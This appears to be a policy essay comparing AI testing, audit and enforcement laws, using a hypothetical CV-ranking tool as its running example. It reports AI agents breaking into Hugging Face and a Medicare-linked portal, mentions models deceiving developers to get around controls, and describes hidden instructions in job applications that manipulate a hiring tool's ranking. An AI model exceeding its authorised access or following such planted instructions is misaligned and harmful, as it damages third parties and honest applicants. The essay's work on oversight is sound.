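| Object | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold | Models from frontier companies operating in Australia |
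| Trigger | Release of a new model; the developer decides the rest | Before the first release to selected partners | Still to be set |
| Method | The developer chooses and describes it | A classified benchmark | Still to be set |
| Effort | The developer chooses | Up to 30 days' access; the rest is undisclosed | Still to be set |
| Pass mark | The developer chooses | None for release | Still to be set |
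| Tester | The developer, which discloses any use of outsiders | Government agencies | Independent evaluators |
| Record | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Kept inside government | Incident reports and framework disclosures |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation | None | "Significant" penalties |

None of the three would do much to help an applicant whom the CV tool ranks unfairly, because they cover developers of the most capable models, not companies that build hiring software on them.

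### When the developer writes the rule

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, critics had objected that the bill would have created new liability for harm, required developers to build in a way to shut models down, and required cloud companies to check who their customers were. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on "trust but verify", and Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

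The enacted text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), places the main duties on developers that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold (ten times the EU's) and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, which capability thresholds and safeguards it uses, and how it involves outside assessors. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

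California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as a developer's failure to publish or update its framework, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Failing to follow the framework is also a violation, so the state can hold a developer to its own promises.

The law's usefulness depends on how developers word their promises. Suppose one developer promises that four outside experts will spend 200 hours attacking each new model, and that it will delay the release until they have retested every critical finding. The Attorney General can ask for the testing log and the retest results. If another developer promises "appropriate red-teaming informed by industry practice", a breach would be very hard to prove. The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, since the state can sue them for breaking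 any specific promise they make.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could relax a limit, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later. The $1 million fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

California could fix the vagueness without choosing any numbers itself. It could require developers to fill in the eight fields in their frameworks for every catastrophic risk, and to publish changes before the releases they affect. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, there are still open choices about how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies are covered and how officials sort incident reports.

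Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues instead that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI has the stronger argument. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't give anyone the job of checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

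### Evidence before rules

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that governments don't yet know enough to write good testing rules. Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves the public exposed. A disclosure law lets officials collect evidence in the meantime. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

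This is a good reason not to write attack methods into a statute. But the approach works only if the state receives the evidence, and in the first big test it did not. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The threshold is high because most of the law's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model can therefore break into another company's systems without its developer having to tell California. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as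 crashes, because near misses are more common and investigators can learn many of the same lessons from them. A law meant to gather evidence should also cover near misses.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told the same outlet that choosing the narrower one was a mistake. But California could fix this problem by lowering the reporting threshold, without reviving SB 1047.

### New York and Illinois

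New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers less time to report most incidents. The deadline is 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. RAISE also sets up an oversight office, but it lacks whistleblower protections. These matter more under a disclosure law than under most other laws, because employees may be the only people who know that a company skipped a test.

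Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement, and the final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), it is the first US law to require an independent third party to audit AI developers' safety practices.

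An audit of practices need not test any model. If the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily, much as a company with a ten-point limit on unequal treatment can keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Illinois audit will be most useful if the frameworks contain promises that an auditor can check.

A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published for discussion in June 2026 goes further. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, license private organisations to audit developers. Licensing would make it harder for a developer to hire an incompetent auditor, though the developer could still look for a lenient one. The bill would also override state laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that even without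 the bill, the three states' laws may face a federal challenge under an existing executive order.

California is now reconsidering audits too. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) supports AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December, because it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

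### Tests that nobody has to take

The federal government briefly considered something close to prior approval. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then spoke of an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". But the order President Trump signed on 2 June, EO 14409, made the process voluntary.

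Agencies first run a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model's early release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

A model that exceeds the classified threshold therefore gets more government attention, but no result, however alarming, obliges the developer to delay the release. The access period of 30 days, or about 21 working days, compares well with what outside testers have usually received and is close to the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can decline to take part.

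Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed the framework by its deadline in early August, and that the tests cover only cybersecurity. The ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon would not in itself make a model a covered model. CAISI has separate agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, and these cover national security more broadly.

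Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, partly because hackers might learn from them. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify, because without a public definition a developer can't predict whether its model will be covered, and nobody outside government can tell whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company. The government could publish the types of task, the confidence level and the rule for combining scores without revealing the questions.

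The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as outside assessors. They would examine models first, and agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way. These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, so the Federation expects the extra cost to be manageable. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, with advice from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. At present a company has no way to know why a competitor got a powerful model first. Both proposals would make the framework more credible, but the government would still be unable to stop a release.

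Supporters of voluntary testing can point to its speed. The White House produced its framework in two months, while the EU is still waiting for most of the AI standards it first requested in 2023. Developers may also share more with officials who can't fine them, and five leading companies have agreed to let CAISI test their models. But a government review just before release comes too late to prevent break-ins like the summer's, which happened during the developers' own tests.

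The cooperation may also be less voluntary than it looks. According to CSIS, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and Anthropic's related model Fable. The government can therefore restrict a model, although the power is blunt because it divides users by nationality and isn't based on any published test result. A developer that knows this may hesitate to decline an invitation.

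### Compulsory evaluation in Australia and South Korea

Australia shifted towards mandatory safeguards after OpenAI reported that in June 2026 one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government ordered a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One recommendation was to consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

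On 10 November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a law and a regulator to enforce it. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents rapidly. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, they would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks. In July, when the government first moved from voluntary to compulsory standards, White & Case expected legislation in early 2027 (*Australian AI Update*).

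Because the plan covers development, it could apply to accidents like the one that prompted it, which a check at release would miss. Its weakness so far is that "independent evaluation" specifies only who does the testing. If the law lets companies decide how many days testers get, how much access they have and what counts as a pass, testers in Australia could get the same short, shallow access that outside testers have often had elsewhere. Australia will also compete with everyone else for the same few hundred specialists.

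Australia's plan is narrower than its earlier proposal for compulsory guardrails on high-risk AI. The government recently abandoned that proposal after two and a half years of consultation, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The guardrails would have imposed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on companies that provide or use AI in high-impact settings. They would have been far more useful to job applicants than a law on frontier models.

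South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists hiring among its "high-impact" uses. Under Article 30, a company that provides a high-impact system must make an effort to get it verified or certified beforehand, and public bodies choosing such a system must give priority to certified products. Because the company only has to make an effort, the maker of the CV tool could ask two certifiers for a quotation, decide that both cost too much, and plausibly claim to have complied.

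For the largest models, Article 32 requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to send the results to the science ministry. The maximum administrative fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The expert attacks planned for the CV tool would cost more than the maximum fine. The preference in public purchasing may therefore influence companies more than the penalties do, at least if they sell to the state.

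The case for compulsory independent evaluation is that a developer's own account of its tests isn't proof, especially when a bad result would delay a product worth billions. There is little evidence yet on whether a legal duty produces better evaluations, because the Illinois law is five months old, Australia has no bill, and South Korea has barely begun to enforce its act.

### Britain's argument over who should go first

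Britain has one of the strongest government testing bodies, AISI, but no law requiring developers to cooperate with it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to change this. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises AISI's work but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when AISI judges its model to be less safe than the company does.

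The committee lists ten gaps in British law, several of which concern things a testing duty would need to specify. The law doesn't define acceptable harm, which a pass mark would require. It provides no right of access to models and no independent verification of safety claims, so it doesn't specify who would do the testing. It doesn't require safety evidence before a release or give the government power to halt one. The committee's recommendations include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

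British ministers want an international agreement first and plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek common safeguards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further on 6 December and rejected a law requiring independent tests, telling the BBC that it was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds opposes such a law because he fears it could restrict access to models from the leading developers, which are in the United States and China.

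The fear has some basis, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a developer might decide that an extra test wasn't worth the trouble. The committee also accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's legal reach. But having no law didn't protect British users in June, when the American directive cut foreigners off from Mythos and Fable. The EU's duties for frontier models have applied since 2025 without driving the main American developers out of Europe. Australia will be a better comparison, since it is a smaller market than Britain and plans to require exactly what Reynolds rejects. If the big developers stay there, his argument will be much weaker.

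An international agreement would still be worth having, because a model released in one country can do damage in another and developers would rather pass one test than many. The committee agrees, and is collecting evidence on a global convention. The two sides differ mainly over what Britain should do while it negotiates. It could start with a law that gave AISI the right to test frontier models before their release in Britain, without setting a pass mark. AISI already tests some of these models by agreement, so the law would mainly affect companies that don't cooperate.

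## Checking compliance after approval

A requirement to test AI systems achieves little if nobody can tell which companies have ignored it. New York City's experience with hiring software is the best-documented example. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

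### What a New York audit measures

Under the rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the CV tool ranks applicants for 50 vacancies, and 200 men and 200 women apply for each. Of the 10,000 men, 600 rank in the top twenty for their vacancy, as do 400 of the 10,000 women. The selection rates are 6% and 4%, so the ratio for women is 0.67.

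American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This test could apply to the CV tool, because it ranks applicants using a scoring scheme. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women scored above the median, the ratio would be 1.00, even though men were 50% more likely to reach the recruiter. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued before the law took effect that the median comparison cannot reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, which later carried out many of the audits. Their criticism is especially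 strong for a tool whose users read only the top 5% of applications.

The audit has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

### Counting the audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They acted like job seekers but did not apply, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. After checks and an email survey, the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, including 11 employers that had published both.

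The other employers may still have complied with the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a CV tool's ranking 40% of the weight and work experience 30% needs an audit, but another employer using the same tool with those weights reversed does not. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

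Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A poor impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas the penalty for a missing audit is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Some of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

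*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits in 44 reports and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low ratio puts the audit in the 53%.

Missing demographic data makes even the good ratios uncertain. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, the tool selects 50 men and 45 women, and another 20 applicants don't state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 in 120 and the ratio 0.75. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Under the same worst-case assumption as in the example, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants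 resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

Some audits did not measure the tool. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too little real data, and at least one auditor generated the scores at random. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so any tool would look fair.

### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to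 complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so even a perfect review of them could not have found an employer that published nothing. Complaints were unlikely to reveal such employers, because an applicant can't complain about a tool that the employer never mentioned.

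The department had few means of doing better. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to make what was probably the most important change, setting up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Its approach may have changed since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and a commissioner who enforces more aggressively.

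Even with more inspectors, the city would have trouble finding employers that quietly decided the law didn't cover them. It could require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file either an audit or a dated explanation of why it needs none. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could compare the explanation with how recruiters use the tool. Keeping the filings in a public register would also stop employers from replacing last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which Gerchick and colleagues observed. The EU's database partly serves this purpose, because providers that claim an exemption for a listed use must register there.

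### When a change requires a new assessment

The New York audit is valid for a year even if the tool changes. A provider could replace the underlying model the day after the audit, and employers could rely on the old result for another 364 days.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The tool company would change its CV software's purpose if it started selling it to decide which employees to promote, while a new colour scheme would affect neither purpose nor compliance.

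Most changes are harder to classify, because a provider often can't know whether a change affects compliance without running the tests again. The Act's preamble is broader, and a change that "may affect" compliance is enough to require a new assessment. A regulator should follow the preamble and require a short, automated test after every change to the model, instructions, extraction program or scoring scheme. The provider would then use the results to decide whether a full assessment is needed.

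Providers can also have changes assessed in advance. Under Article 43, a system that continues to learn after release needs no new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the start and described in the technical documentation. American medical device law similarly allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the planned changes, their possible effects and how it will test them.

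For the CV tool, a useful plan might cover monthly additions to the list of recognised job titles. It would limit changes to that list, require the test on the 2,000 matched pairs for each trait before every update, and require the previous version to be restored if the tool failed. A plan to "improve ranking quality over time" would cover almost any change, so an authority should refuse to treat changes under it as planned.

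### When the supplier changes the model

The hardest case is a change the tool company didn't make. If the company's code requests a supplier's model by a general name, the supplier can put a new version behind that name. The tool may then rank people differently, even though the company's own code hasn't changed.

The Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to a change to the system and doesn't specify who must make it, so the better reading is that a new model can qualify even if the provider had no part in the change. Any other reading would leave applicants without protection against the change most likely to affect them. The same question arises for tools already on sale when the high-risk duties start, which stay exempt until their design changes significantly, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a new model didn't count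 as a significant design change, a provider could replace the most important part of an exempt tool every year and never have the tool assessed.

The tool company can ask for a fixed model version, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the company may not notice if the host changes how it runs the model. To detect such changes, the company can submit the same 300 CVs every week, most of them ranked close to twentieth place, and compare the results with a reference run. In the earlier hypothetical test, about 8% of identical CVs got a different result the second time, so about 25 differences would be normal. More than 40 would rarely happen by chance, so the company should then run the matched pairs again, because the weekly check can't show whether the new rankings are unfair.

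### A record that an inspector can question

An inspector may be unable to repeat a test two years later because the supplier has withdrawn the model. The provider's record may then be the only evidence of how the tool behaved.

| What the provider keeps | What an inspector can check | How a gap might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers for the tool and model, and the name of the host | Whether testers examined the product on sale | The report gives only a product name, and the model changed twice that year |
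| Instructions and settings | Whether employers get the same set-up | A repeat test with the normal settings gives a different gap |
| All test CVs, and the applications ranked with them | Whether the test covered the risk | The 2,000 pairs turn out to be 40 CVs with small changes |
| Raw outputs, with times | Whether the totals are right | The percentages don't match the counts |
| Dated grading rules | Whether the provider changed the definition of failure | The rules are newer than the results |
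| Failed and abandoned runs | Whether the provider reported only its best attempt | Run numbers jump from 3 to 7 |
| Repairs and retests | What changed between versions | The new version contains changes that the repair log omits |

Several of these gaps are common in New York's audits. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants and people selected in the same table. They couldn't identify the date of first use in 86% of the audits, or the type of job in 62%. When a tool's ratios changed from 2023 to 2024, they often couldn't tell whether the tool itself had changed, because the reports had no version numbers.

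A careful provider could still delete a bad run and renumber the rest, so an inspector needs evidence from outside the company, such as the model supplier's bills. If the bills show three times as many calls on the test dates as the log does, the provider has to explain the difference. The provider can also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the test. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone later edits the log, it will no longer match the fingerprint the regulator holds. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, so the provider can send it without disclosing secrets.

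The EU requires providers to keep an AI system's technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for the logs it generates in use is only six months. A job applicant who learns after eight months that a hiring tool may have treated her unfairly could find that the log of her ranking no longer exists. Logs from hiring tools should be kept for at least as long as applicants have to bring a discrimination claim.

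### Monitoring and incidents

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. They must follow a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to impose a binding template for these plans. The 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

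This flexibility lets a provider choose what to monitor. The company behind the CV tool could track how often the service goes down and how satisfied employers are, without ever checking who gets an interview. A regulator should expect the company's monitoring plan to include monthly tests with matched pairs and, where employers can lawfully share the data, selection rates for real applicants.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory rankings can qualify without physical harm. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly covers physical injury and catastrophic risk. The general deadline under Article 73 is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for widespread or infrastructure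 incidents. The tool company would report to a national authority, but a company that builds both the model and the system usually reports to the AI Office.

There is often no obvious moment when a provider discovers that its software discriminates. A provider that never compares results for men and women can say that it never became aware of a problem. The monitoring plan should therefore specify a test result that starts the reporting deadline, such as a monthly matched-pair test in which the confidence interval for the gap between men and women excludes zero.

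The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act may not cover hidden instructions in job applications. If an agency uses them to get its clients into a hiring tool's top twenty, honest applicants lose places, but this may not breach any law on fundamental rights. A testing duty for hiring tools should list successful manipulation as a reportable incident.

Suppose an employer notices that one agency's candidates always rank near the top, and finds instructions hidden in their scanned reference letters. The tool's provider should first save the affected version, files and logs. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before making any change that could affect a later investigation of the cause. It should then reproduce the failure, repair it and run the same retests as after a red-team exercise. Finally, it should add the trick to its permanent test collection and search other employers'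 logs for it, to find applicants who have already been harmed.

### Staying formally outside a rule

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" to mean conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. It describes three ways a company might do this under the AI Act: staying outside the law's scope, claiming an exemption, or moving into a less regulated category. Most of its evidence comes from other fields because the Act is new. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover.

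The company behind the CV tool might add a "human veneer" by making a recruiter click "confirm" before the ranking takes effect, then describe the ranking as only advice. It might also claim that the software only performs a narrow procedural task. Or it might prohibit hiring uses in its terms while its salespeople demonstrate the tool to recruiters.

Some ways of staying outside a rule are legitimate. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, which protects New York applicants from an unaudited tool.

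A regulator can test a claim of human control by looking at what people do with the tool's output. If recruiters open 98% of the CVs in the top twenty and 1% of the others, the ranking largely determines who gets considered, regardless of the wording of the contract. The tool's logs usually contain this information. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, an authority can reassess a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

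### From correction to withdrawal

If an EU authority finds that a system breaks the Act's requirements and presents a risk, it can order the provider to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. Article 82 also lets the authority order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. That power could matter a great deal for a tool that passed only because its provider chose a lax limit.

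A provider that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher limit applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €4 million can thus be fined at most €120,000.

The fine may be too small to deter a company from skipping tests. The expert attacks planned for the CV tool cost about €30,000. If authorities caught one skipped exercise in five, the fine would have to exceed €150,000 for skipping to cost more on average than testing. For a small provider, the threat of withdrawal is probably the stronger sanction, because losing the right to sell its only product could close the company. But sudden withdrawal disrupts employers in the middle of recruiting, so an authority may hesitate to use it. Letting the provider return to the last version that passed would often be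 a good compromise.

### Enforcement without a testing law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI testing law to enforce, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

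A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If a developer advertised that outside experts test every model before release, but its records showed they had tested only half, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The agency can subpoena a company's test records and compare them with its public statements, which New York's inspectors rarely did.

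The FTC has applied this approach to claims about bias. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The company settled, and the resulting order bars it from making such claims without competent and reliable testing.

General consumer law already exists and applies to products nobody foresaw, but it doesn't set a minimum test. A company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception, and unfairness is difficult to prove when applicants don't know why they were rejected. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless a more specific rule applies, though it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks an order. Consumer law is therefore useful against false claims about tests, but it is a poor substitute for requiring companies to carry them out.

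### Trigger, record and consequence for the CV tool

A regulator could fill in the trigger field like this:

| Event | Required test |
|---|---|
| First release, a new purpose or a new model | All tests by an outside firm, before employers get the new version |
| A change described in an approved plan | The tests in the plan, run by the provider before the change takes effect |
| Any other change to instructions, extraction, scoring or filters | Matched pairs and automated attacks, run by the provider before the change takes effect |
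| More than 40 differences in the weekly check of 300 CVs | Matched pairs within five business days |
| A reported incident | A test that reproduces the failure, then all tests for that risk after the repair |
| Twelve months since the last full assessment | All tests by an outside firm |

The tool company's contract should require the supplier to give at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a model. Otherwise, the company may have to choose between an untested model and no service.

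The provider keeps every item in the earlier table for ten years after it last sells that version, and sends the regulator a fingerprint of each test log on the day of the test. It publishes the version number, date, measures and results of every completed assessment, and leaves earlier results online. Test CVs and attack texts stay confidential, but the regulator can inspect them within five business days of asking.

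A new version that fails a test stays off the market until it passes a retest, and the failed result remains in the record. If a version that employers already use fails, the provider has five business days to return to the last version that passed or suspend the ranking. The provider must also tell every affected employer, and recruiters must read the applications for open vacancies without using the ranking. A missing test or an altered log counts as a failure, so that a provider can't gain by hiding a bad result. For repeated or deliberate breaches, the regulator orders withdrawal and imposes a fine larger than the provider could expect to save by skipping the tests.
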